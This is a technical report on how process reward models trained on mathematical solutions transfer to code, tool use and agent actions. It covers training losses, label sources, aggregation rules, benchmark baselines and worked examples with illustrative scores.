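# How step judges trained on mathematics perform on code, tool use and agent actions

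## What a step judge is and how its transfer is measured

Large language models usually work through a hard problem in written steps before answering. A step judge is a second model that scores each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for these scores. Developers can use them while a model is answering, to pick the best of several attempts or to steer a search. They can also use them as rewards in training, so that the model learns from its individual steps as well as its final answer.

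Most published step judges were trained on worked mathematical solutions, where a step is usually either right or wrong and anyone can check the final answer. Language models now also write programs, call outside tools and operate web pages, and developers would like to score those steps too. This report covers how well a math-trained judge, one whose step labels all come from mathematical solutions, scores them. A task is out-of-domain for a judge if none of the judge's training labels came from that kind of task.

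### A solution scored line by line

One problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The solution below is shortened from a language model's real attempt. The scores are invented for illustration and run from 0 (surely wrong) to 1 (surely right).

| Line | What the model wrote | Correct? | Score |
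|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break both numbers into prime factors and keep what they share. | yes | 0.98 |
| 2 | 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | no | 0.40 |
| 3 | 20! contains 2¹⁸ and 5⁴. | yes | 0.96 |
| 4 | The greatest common factor is 2⁹ × 5⁴ = 320,000. | no | 0.90 |

The error is in line 2. The product 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000, while 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵, and the correct answer is 2⁶ × 5⁴, or 40,000. Line 3 is true on its own, and line 4 calculates correctly from a wrong number. An outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained on final results and gives the whole solution one score, can at best show that the solution contains an error. With a cutoff of 0.5, the step judge in the table flags line 2 but accepts line 4, which is a fairly common kind of failure.

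### Three kinds of judge

A step judge trained on step-level labels is called a process reward model (PRM). There are two kinds of PRM, and a third kind of step judge has no such training.

A classifier judge (a "discriminative" PRM in the papers) reads the problem and the solution up to the current step, then outputs a score without writing any text first. Zheng and colleagues write the score of step t as σ(f(x, s₁…s_t)), where x is the problem, s₁…s_t are the steps so far, f is the model and σ maps its output to a number between 0 and 1. Such a judge is usually built from an existing language model. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the part of Qwen2.5 models that predicts the next word with two small layers that produce a single score. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps that part, trains the model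 to answer with one of two label words, and uses the probability of the positive word as the score.

A reasoning judge (a "generative" PRM) reads the same material but writes out a check of the work before scoring it. Its training data must therefore include written checks, which are scarce. For *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) had another model, QwQ-32B, review solutions step by step and stop at the first mistake. They discarded every review whose verdicts disagreed with the existing step labels and trained their judge to reproduce the rest word by word. In use, the judge writes several reviews of each solution (16 in the mathematical tests), each ending with the question of whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the summed probabilities of "Yes" and "No", averaged over the reviews.

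A prompted judge is a general language model that is given instructions but no training for the task. Its definition of a good step comes entirely from those instructions. Lee and colleagues reprint one prompt that describes good, acceptable and bad steps in a few lines each and instructs the judge to give the position of the earliest bad one. Because this prompt is meant for producing training labels, it also includes the correct answer, which a judge in ordinary use does not have. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 general models the complete record of work by an agent, a language model that acts through tools, and asked them to label every step.

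Two problems complicate comparisons between prompted and classifier judges. First, a prompted judge given the whole record can use later events to find an error in an earlier step, whereas a classifier judge scoring step 3 receives only steps 1 to 3. Some of what looks like better judgment may be hindsight. Second, the term "out-of-domain" fits a prompted judge badly. It had no step labels from any domain, but its general training almost certainly included plenty of program code, and developers seldom publish enough to show what else it included. If such a judge does well on code, the result may come from that training rather than from any transfer.

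### The training loss

A classifier judge learns by paying a penalty for each step it scores badly. The standard penalty is binary cross-entropy. If p is the judge's score for a step and z is the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), the penalty is

ℓ = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

which is close to zero when the score agrees with the label and grows without limit as the judge becomes confidently wrong. Lee and colleagues average this over the steps of a solution, but only as far as T′, the first wrong step, or the last step if there is no mistake:

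L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T′) / T′

In the worked example, T′ is 2. Line 1 has label 1 and score 0.98, so its loss is 0.02. Line 2 has label 0 and score 0.40, so its loss is 0.51. The loss for the solution is the average of the two, about 0.27. If the judge had given line 2 a score of 0.95, the loss for that line would have been 3.0. Lines 3 and 4 add nothing to the loss whatever their scores, so a judge trained this way can give line 4 a 0.90 without being penalized.

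Cutting a solution at the first mistake assumes that every step after a wrong one is also wrong, an assumption that Lee and colleagues find in much of the literature. Line 3 is a counterexample, and so are solutions that recover from an error. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer. Not all training methods make this cut. The loss that Chen and colleagues give covers every step, so two classifier judges trained on the same labeled solutions may have learned different things about what happens after an error.

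### PRM800K, the usual training set

The labels themselves very often come from PRM800K, a public set of 800,000 human judgments on single steps, spread over roughly 75,000 model-written solutions to MATH problems. The greatest-common-factor problem above is one of them. Its makers trained a PRM on the labels, and with it their system solved 78% of the problems in a representative sample of the MATH test set. (That PRM gave the full-length version of the faulty solution a score of about 0.01.)

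Labelers rated a step +1 if it was good, −1 if it was wrong, and 0 if it was not incorrect but made no progress, as when it restated what the problem asks for. The loss above accepts only two values, so anyone who uses it to train on PRM800K has to count the zeros as right or wrong.

Labelers rated the steps in PRM800K in two phases. In the first, they often rated several possible next steps at the same point. In the second, they rated complete solutions, selected with the help of the best PRM so far, and stopped at the first mistake. Training on those solutions leaves little choice but to cut off the loss there, since later steps have no labels. The training set also includes 4,500 problems from the official MATH test set, with only 500 kept for testing, so a judge trained on PRM800K may have seen most of the official test problems.

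Human labels are expensive, and Zheng and colleagues divide the alternatives into automatic labeling and combinations of human and automatic labeling. The main automatic method for mathematics, rollout labeling, estimates whether a step is sound by completing the solution many times from that point and counting how many completions succeed.

### From step scores to one score

Comparing whole solutions requires combining each one's step scores into a single number, which is called aggregation. The minimum uses the lowest step score, the product multiplies the scores as if they were independent probabilities that each step is right, and the mean averages them. Suppose the faulty solution above competes with a second attempt that reaches 40,000 by an unfamiliar route, and the judge therefore gives each of its four lines only 0.60.

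| Rule | Faulty solution (0.98, 0.40, 0.96, 0.90) | Correct solution (0.60 four times) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | correct |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.13 | faulty |
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.60 | faulty |

Every row uses the same judge and differs only in how the step scores are combined. With the mean, three high-scoring steps can outweigh one bad step. With the product, four slightly reduced step scores are enough to give the correct solution a low overall score. The product also penalizes long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.95 each multiply out to 0.36.

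In practice the rules differ less than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, with a classifier judge choosing among 16 solutions from each of five answer-writing models. The minimum and the product scored within half a percentage point of each other for all five models, and the mean scored 0.3 to 2.5 points below the minimum. They call these differences marginal, which is true for most purposes, but the gaps between kinds of judge can be just as small, so a comparison of judges is hard to interpret if it leaves out the aggregation rule. On solutions by the model SmolLM3-3B, the classifier judge scored 60.3% with the minimum, ahead of a reasoning judge at 59.7%, but only 57.8% with the mean.

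### Four measures of a judge's skill

Researchers measure step judges in four main ways, and a percentage means little until one knows what a judge with no skill would get.

**Choice between two actions.** The judge sees the history of a task and two possible next actions, one right and one wrong, and has to prefer the right one. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 such cases, built from the work of tool-using agents. Guessing scores 50% on average, compared with 20% when there are five candidates and one right answer. With 984 cases, a guesser will usually score between about 47% and 53%, so a score of 52% doesn't show that a judge is better than guessing. Language models can also favor whichever option comes first, so Li and colleagues shuffle the two actions when they train their own judges.

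**Step accuracy.** This is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the reference label. The no-skill score is the share of the commonest label, because a judge can give that label every time without reading anything. It varies a great deal. Fan and colleagues labeled 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and report the label shares separately for successful and failed runs. Weighting those shares by the number and average length of the runs gives roughly these figures for the four parts of their benchmark:

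| Part | Kind of task | Commonest label | Score for always giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | questions answered by searching Wikipedia | correct | 53% |
| GAIA | research on the open web | incorrect | 52% |
| BFCL | series of tool calls | correct | 77% |
| τ²-Bench | long service conversations | correct | 66% |

A judge with 70% step accuracy would be well above the no-skill score on GAIA and below it on BFCL. Using 33% as the baseline because there are three labels would make almost any judge look good. Classifier judges with only two possible outputs also get every neutral step wrong unless someone adds a rule that turns middling scores into a neutral verdict.

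**First-error accuracy** is scored per trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's actions and the environment's responses (for mathematics, the whole solution). The judge succeeds if it names the same first wrong step as the reference labels, or agrees that there is none. Naming a nearby step earns no credit. A judge that picks at random among the possible answers scores 1/(T + 1) on a trajectory of T steps, which is 20% for the four-line solution above and about 6% for a run of 16 steps. A judge that always answers "no error" scores the share of trajectories that are free of errors. If half of them are, it gets 50% without finding a single mistake, so that share needs to be reported alongside the accuracy.

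In best-of-N, a model writes N candidate solutions and the judge keeps the one it scores highest. The **gain in best-of-N** is the increase in the share of problems solved compared with taking a single candidate. A judge that scores at random produces no gain. Majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, is a stronger baseline and needs no judge. The share of problems solved cannot exceed pass@N, the share for which at least one candidate is right.

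Lee and colleagues report all of these measures for a classifier judge on MMLU-Pro with N = 16. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the solutions, a single candidate was right 50.3% of the time, the majority vote 57.5% and the judge's pick 64.9%, with a ceiling of 85.9%. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the same four figures were 65.9%, 72.0%, 72.6% and 90.2%. The judge therefore beat the majority vote by more than seven points with the 8B model's solutions, but by less than one point with the 70B model's. The gain depends on the model that generates the candidates as well as on the judge, so a gain measured in one study doesn't carry over to another that uses a different generator.

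The four measures can also give different results for the same judge. Step accuracy and first-error accuracy depend on a cutoff that turns scores into verdicts, while the other two only require the better option to score higher. If a math-trained judge scores everything in an unfamiliar domain too low but ranks it correctly, it will fail on the measures that use a cutoff and do fine in best-of-N.

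### What a fair test holds fixed

Comparing different judges on identical cases measures transfer better than comparing one judge's accuracy on two tasks. The comparison could be between a math-trained judge and one trained on tool calls, or between a classifier judge and a prompted one. The difference between one judge's accuracy on mathematics and its accuracy on, say, tool calls is close to meaningless, because the two tests differ in difficulty and in the score a judge with no skill would get.

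A comparison between judges can show the effect of one change only if four other things stay the same: the base model the judges start from, its size, the amount of training data, and the source of the labels. A difference in any of these can produce a gap by itself. Chen and colleagues trained judges on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, usually used to measure its size) and found that accuracy on mathematics rose quickly with size at first and then leveled off. They also found that judges trained on equal samples from three mathematical datasets performed differently, so the origin and quality of the labels matter even when the quantity is the same. A prompted judge has, by definition, no step-label training, so the closest thing to a controlled comparison with a trained judge is to prompt one copy of a base model and train another.

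Published comparisons usually fall short of this. Li and colleagues rank GPT-5, judges for mathematics and web pages with seven or eight billion parameters, and their own four-billion-parameter judges on a single scale. The ranking is useful for choosing a judge, but it doesn't separate the effect of the kind of judge from the effects of its size and training. Chen and colleagues come closer in their comparison of mathematics and code, where both judges start from Qwen2.5-72B and so share a base model and size. However, they report a sample size of 400,000 for each mathematical dataset and none for the code data. The labels also came from different sources, since a language model labeled the code steps while people supplied some of the mathematical labels.

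Few studies hold all four conditions fixed. Lee and colleagues come closest. Their classifier and reasoning judges share a base model and, for MMLU-Pro, the underlying step labels, which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct supplied. But they trained the classifier judge on 84,098 solutions and the reasoning judge on 94,156 written reviews, the 28% that remained after filtering, and the reviews used QwQ-32B as a second teacher. Lee and colleagues observe that even within mathematics, researchers rarely compare judges on a shared base model.

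## What changes when a step is an action

A math-trained judge scores steps by the standard used to label its training data. That standard is either whether a person found the step correct or whether the solution can still reach the right answer from there. The two usually agree on easy problems but quickly diverge when the steps are an agent's actions. A third standard, whether the step brought the agent closer to its goal, can disagree with both.

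### What human labels measure

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives the labeling instructions for PRM800K. Labelers knew the final answer but had no reference solution. A step had to be correct, appropriate, reasonable and easy to verify to avoid a negative rating, so labelers could rate a true statement negative if it skipped too much work.

Progress distinguished a positive rating from a neutral one, but it mostly stops affecting the score when the judge is used. Lightman and colleagues tried four ways of scoring whole solutions, and the best one multiplied the step scores and counted neutral steps as positive. The remaining score measures whether a step is correct and reasonable given the lines above it, so a correct step that leads nowhere can get full marks.

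### Rollout labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces the human labeler with a calculation. It defines a good step by its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate that potential, a language model completes the solution N times from the step, and a program counts the number of completions, c, that end in the correct answer. There are two ways to turn the count into a label:

soft label = c / N

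hard label = 1 if c ≥ 1, and 0 if c = 0

Here is the faulty greatest-common-factor solution again, with N = 8 and invented counts. The correct answer is 40,000.

| Line | Correct? | Completions reaching 40,000 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan: compare prime factors | yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. 200,000 = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | no | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3. 20! contains 2¹⁸ and 5⁴ | yes | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
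| 4. The answer is 320,000 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the completions from line 2 corrected the bad factorization, which is enough to give that line a hard label of 1. The hard labels therefore place the first error at line 4, while a human labeler would place it at line 2. Line 3, which is true, has a lower soft label than line 2, which is false.

Hard labels can be wrong in both directions. Suppose each completion from a step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A wrong step would therefore get a "correct" label 57% of the time, while a correct step in a very difficult problem would get a "wrong" label 43% of the time. In a hand check of 160 steps, *Math-Shepherd* found that 86% of its labels were accurate with four completions per step. Accuracy fell as the number of completions grew, probably because a wrong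 step had more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

### How much the noise matters

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained classifier judges from one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on labels from different sources. They tested each judge on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection. The ProcessBench score is an F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the judge finds the first error and the share of correct solutions it accepts.

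| Source of the labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A prompted 72B model, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. Replacing rollout labels with a model's verdicts on the same 860,000 solutions raised F1 by 6.4 points. Human labels raised it another ten points with far fewer solutions, but the solutions and problems were also different, so that gain can't be attributed to the labels alone.

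Rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On grade-school problems, they gave the best F1 of the four sources, 74.0. On olympiad problems, the judge trained on them accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions and located the first error in 12.7% of the faulty ones. The judge trained on the prompted model's verdicts scored 97.1% and 24.7%. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which rollouts and the prompted model agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data remained. A judge trained on that subset did about as well as one trained on all the model's verdicts.

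In best-of-8 the order of the last three rows reverses, although the differences are small and none of these judges beat the majority vote at 66.2%. Best-of-N gives credit for any right answer, so a judge isn't penalized for choosing a solution that contains a wrong step but still reaches the right answer. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the judge trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the judge trained on PRM800K.

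Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on rollout labels learns to forecast the outcome. Its forecast at the last step already covers the whole solution, so multiplying the step forecasts or taking their minimum makes little sense. They found that the last step's score alone worked best for judges trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum suited judges trained on human or model verdicts. Anyone who moves a judge to a new task with the wrong aggregation rule could mistake the resulting drop in performance for poor transfer.

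In mathematics, judging a step by forecasting whether the solution will succeed can be seen as a defect, because the step is right or wrong whatever happens later. Many of an agent's steps are neither true nor false, so a forecast may be the better label for them.

### One task under three definitions

Suppose an office agent has to send a client, Priya Shah, her signed contract, and company policy forbids sending one client's documents to another. The agent succeeds if Shah ends up with her contract. The table below uses invented numbers. The chance of success after each step is the share of eight completions from that point that succeed. It was 0.75 before the agent did anything. Progress is the change in that chance since the previous step.

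| Step | Action and response | All statements true? | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the shared drive for "Shah contract". No results. | yes | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| 2 | Opens the client archive and enters Shah's number as 418 (it is 481). A signed contract comes back. | no | 0.50 | −0.125 |
| 3 | Emails "the contract from file 418" to Shah's correct address. | yes | 0.25 | −0.25 |
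| 4 | Rereads the file, sees another client's name and fetches file 481. | yes | 0.875 | +0.625 |
| 5 | Emails the right contract and asks Shah to delete the first one. | yes | 1.00 | +0.125 |

Step 3 is the worst because its email discloses another client's contract. The email contains no false statement, since the file did come from folder 418 and the address was right. A judge that checks whether each line is true can pass it for the same reason it can pass a correct calculation that starts from a wrong number.

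The forecast drops after step 3, but only because the agent might now think it has finished. Converted to hard rollout labels, all five steps would be good ones, including the disclosure. Progress is negative for step 3 and also for step 1, a sensible search that used up some of the agent's limited number of steps. It is highest for step 4, which mostly repaired the agent's own damage. (Blundering and recovering doesn't pay overall, because the progress scores always add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, here 0.25.)

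A stricter test of success could require that nobody's contract leaks. Every completion after step 3 would then fail, so the chance of success would stay at zero and steps 4 and 5 would score no progress. The agent did the right thing in both steps, but neither the forecast nor the progress score would distinguish its clean-up from doing nothing.

Correctness labels have a related gap. In the main phase of PRM800K, the labels end at the first mistake. If this run were labeled the same way, the email and the correction would have no labels, and those are the steps a supervisor would most want scored.

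### What a judge of actions has to take into account

Much of the evidence for judging an action is in the environment's response. A reader can check a line of algebra against the lines above it, but whether Shah's number is 418 or 481 depends on what the database contains. The evidence available to the judge therefore depends on when it scores the step. In *AgentPRM* (2025), by Xi, Liao and colleagues, the judge scores a proposed action from the history so far, before any response to it, as it must when the scores are used to choose between actions. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (2026), by Fan, Zheng and colleagues, the judge reads the complete run, including every response and a last line giving the outcome. Both judges score step 2, but the second has far more evidence.

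An action can also be well formed and still break a rule. The email tool accepts any attachment and any address, so step 3 is a violation only because of the policy. *StepSafe* (2026) checks for this kind of confusion in its safety labels. One model labels the agent's steps, and a second checks the labels against a list of likely mistakes, including assuming that the agent may use a tool because it is available, inventing a consent requirement that the policy doesn't contain, and treating a proposed action as already carried out. The rules of mathematics are the same in every problem, so training on mathematics gives a judge little practice in looking up which rules apply.

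Exploration is harder to score than either of these. A search that finds nothing can be worth making, and Fan and colleagues label such steps neutral in AgentProcessBench. Xi and colleagues mention an agent that must leave the page where it wants to comment and log in before it can post. Scoring the agent by how near it looks to its goal could penalize that step. This is less of a problem for forecasting, because an accurate forecast would give credit for logging in.

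People and models may also disagree about what was useful. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers a system that answers questions by searching, a frontier model audited a model's step labels. Agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For reasoning steps, the labeler had to decide whether the text added useful new information. These steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 figure is rough.

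Sensible judgments of progress can still be bad rewards. Fan, Zheng and colleagues asked a general model whether each step of a run had made progress. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an untrained agent usually picks wrong options and buys wrong products, so buying scored below average and searching scored well above it. Using those scores directly as rewards would have trained the agent to browse more and buy less. The researchers noticed this before training and compared purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches. Adding the adjusted scores to a standard training method raised the agent's success rate from 59.1% to 72.2%.

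Finally, some actions are irreversible. Xi and colleagues use the example of a bad click, which the agent undoes with the back button, to show that agent tasks lack clear-cut correctness. An agent can't undo a sent email that way. Irreversibility also makes steps harder to label, because a rollout has to restart from the middle of a run. Restarting a written solution requires only the text so far, while restarting an agent's run requires an environment that someone can reset, usually a simulation.

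### Promise and progress in AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues drop correctness and train a judge on the two quantities in the last columns of the contract example. *Promise* is the expected success of the run after taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a). *Progress* is the change in promise since the previous step:

A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The training loss is L_Q + β L_A. The first term penalizes errors in promise, the second penalizes errors in progress, and β is 1 in the experiments. Progress is the difference in promise between neighboring steps, so the second term adds no new information, but it adds a penalty when the errors on those steps differ. A judge that rates both steps 0.1 too high still gets the difference right and receives no extra penalty, but one that rates the first 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low is wrong about progress by 0.2.

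The method also has the agent make 16 full runs per task instead of completing the task many times from every step. The last step's label is the real outcome, and each earlier step's label combines the judge's current estimates for that step and later ones. On WebShop, ordinary rollout labeling generated 1.9 times as much text but produced a weaker judge, with 70.5% success against 76.0%.

Xi and colleagues tested their judges in WebShop, in BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions) and in TextCraft (a crafting game based on Minecraft recipes). They used the judges to guide a search that kept the eight best partial runs at each stage and tried eight next actions from each. The table shows the results with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Scores are success rates for WebShop and TextCraft, and average reward on a 100-point scale for BabyAI. The mathematics row shows results on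 GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

| Task | Outcome reward model | Promise only | Promise and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| GSM8K | 72.9 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The agent tests have only 90 to 100 tasks each, so the 0.7-point lead over the promise-only judge in BabyAI is too small to mean anything, while the lead of around 20 points in WebShop is hard to attribute to chance. With the smallest model and the narrowest search, the promise-only judge did better in BabyAI, at 84.6 against 82.9. The best evidence here that the progress term itself helps comes from a separate test on the 3B model, in which removing the term from the loss lowered performance on the agent tasks under every sampling strategy tried.

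All three agent environments are simulations, so the search can try seven branches that buy the wrong product and then discard them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how useful a judge would be when a wrong purchase is final.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies scoring by change outside agents, to writing tests that expose bugs in programs. It labels a reasoning step by comparing its rollout success rate with that of the previous step. If there is no previous step, or the previous success rate was zero, it instead requires at least half the completions to succeed. The researchers checked 450 labels by hand and corrected 46.

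### Which causes of poor transfer have evidence

Zhang and colleagues showed that changing only the labels, while keeping the base model and solutions fixed, can change what a judge detects, but they studied only mathematics. Xi and colleagues showed that a progress term helps a judge of actions, but they trained all their agent judges on agent runs. Neither study had a math-trained judge score actions. Fan, Zheng and colleagues state that trained PRMs transfer poorly, citing earlier work.

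So math-trained judges plausibly lose accuracy on actions because they learned the wrong meaning of "good", though these studies have not shown this. That meaning can differ even between two mathematical datasets. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a judge to flag the first unjustified step in a proof, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. The researchers think this difference explains most of their judge's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they have not tested this directly. The judge placed 158 flags too early after 532 training updates, 236 after 1,282 and 379 after 1,332. This increase is consistent with their explanation, but also with the judge simply becoming too strict.

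A step judge trained on mathematics may do badly on agent runs because the text is unfamiliar. Agent runs contain tool calls, error messages and long page contents that look nothing like a competition solution. The judge may also lack the policy or database entry it needs. Training on agent text could fix the first problem, and better access to evidence could fix the second. If the judge has learned the wrong definition of a good step, it needs new labels.

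Breaking errors down by type of step would help to tell these two explanations apart. If the definition causes the errors, a math-trained judge should still catch false statements in an agent run and go wrong mainly on fruitless searches, rule violations and corrections. If unfamiliar text causes them, the judge should do worse on every type of step. A stronger test would be to label one set of agent runs twice, once for correctness and once for progress, and train a separate copy of the same base model on each set of labels.

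## Harder mathematics and other written subjects

A good step in a written answer about law or biology, much like one in a mathematical solution, is true and follows from what came before. If a math-trained judge does badly on such steps, the main cause is probably not that it confuses correctness with progress. Tests on harder mathematics and other written subjects show how much accuracy a judge can lose even when it isn't judging actions.

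### The exam test of 2023

Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from two mathematics contests, the AMC10 and AMC12. These tests came out after the model's pre-training data was compiled, so it couldn't have memorized the questions. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each question, and each judge picked one.

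| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including the two outside mathematics, while the ORM did worse than the majority vote on all three AP exams. Lightman and colleagues concluded that the PRM could tolerate a modest shift away from its training data, but said it was unknown how broadly their results would hold beyond mathematics.

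The evidence for transfer to science is thin. The PRM answered about 27 more questions correctly than the majority vote, but 20 of those were in calculus or the contests. Its lead in chemistry and physics combined was seven questions out of 105, and those exams also involve a good deal of calculation. The PRM also started from GPT-4, which is almost certainly much larger than the seven- or eight-billion-parameter models behind most later public judges.

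### Harder problems in ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer within mathematics, from easier problems to harder ones. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions by twelve language models: 400 to grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two at olympiad level. Three experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more reviewed the solution, which stayed in the benchmark only if three experts agreed. This rule excluded about 30% of the candidate solutions, so the hardest ones to judge may be missing.

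Half the solutions in each set reach the right answer, but 3.5% of those on GSM8K and 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH contain a wrong step. The higher rate on Omni-MATH may help explain why rollout labels did worst on hard problems.

The prompted judges received the whole solution and wrote a critique before naming the first wrong paragraph. Each open model's answer is a vote over eight critiques. The scores are F1, calculated as in the earlier comparison of label sources.

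| Judge | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, rollout labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM, training undisclosed | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | prompted | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
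| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Skywork's judge and the prompted 14-billion-parameter Qwen model score almost the same on the two easier sets, but the prompted model scores about twice as high on the two olympiad sets. Skywork's judge was far too strict on the olympiad problems, accepting only 31.9% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 82.9% on GSM8K. Its cutoff was chosen on GSM8K, which might have unfairly lowered its olympiad scores, but even the best possible cutoff for each olympiad set raised them only to 27.1 and 23.1.

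The judge trained on human labels held up much better. Its score fell 23.9 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, about the same as the prompted 72B model's drop of 24.0. Training a judge on easier mathematics therefore doesn't necessarily make it lose more on harder problems than a prompted model does. Zheng and colleagues suspect that automatic labels caused the other judges' larger drops, although the public judges they tested also differ in base model and training data.

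In the table's fairest comparison, where both judges share a base model, the trained judge beats the prompted one, which reverses the headline result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averages 19.9 across the four sets when prompted and 56.5 after training on human labels. It does poorly when prompted because it was built to solve problems and seldom marks a step as wrong (on MATH it found 14.8% of the errors). The general-purpose Qwen model of the same size does better when prompted, but still averages only 32.6. The prompted judges that beat the best PRM were much larger, trained for long reasoning, or proprietary models of undisclosed size.

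PRMs have since improved too. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) lists an average of 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on a large unpublished set of mathematical solutions. That is above every prompted judge in the 2024 comparison except o1-mini, though newer prompted models would presumably score higher. In a September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM again came first overall on ProcessBench. The paper attributes this to the model's additional step labels.

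### One model, prompted in two ways

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge trained without step labels or correct answers beat its own base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on all four parts of ProcessBench. This seems to conflict with the 2024 result, in which the same 14B model did well when prompted.

Their method starts from the model's own opinion of each step. The prompt tells it to reply with a plus for a correct step or a minus for a wrong one, and nothing else. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of those two replies, the score for a first error at step j is

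S(j) = log p⁻_j + log p⁺_1 + … + log p⁺_{j−1}

Suppose the model gives the four lines of the greatest-common-factor solution plus probabilities of 0.98, 0.40, 0.96 and 0.90, the invented scores used earlier. The probability that the first error is in line 2 is 0.98 × 0.60, or 0.59. The probability that there is no error is the product of all four numbers, 0.34. Every other possibility is below 0.04, so the model picks line 2. The prompted baseline applies this method to one solution at a time.

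For training, Gadetsky and colleagues put about 13 solutions in a row, each with a proposed error position, so the earlier solutions and their proposed labels served as examples for the later ones. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to propose positions that score well together. The joint score could be very high if every solution received the same verdict, so they added a penalty for batches in which nearly all the proposals were "first step" or "no error". The trained judge scores each solution separately.

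Putting both ways of prompting the model in one table shows that the results are consistent. The first two rows come from Gadetsky and colleagues and the last two from Zheng and colleagues.

| Use of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, plus or minus only | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Trained without labels | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
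| Prompted, one written critique | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 |
| Prompted, vote over eight critiques | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

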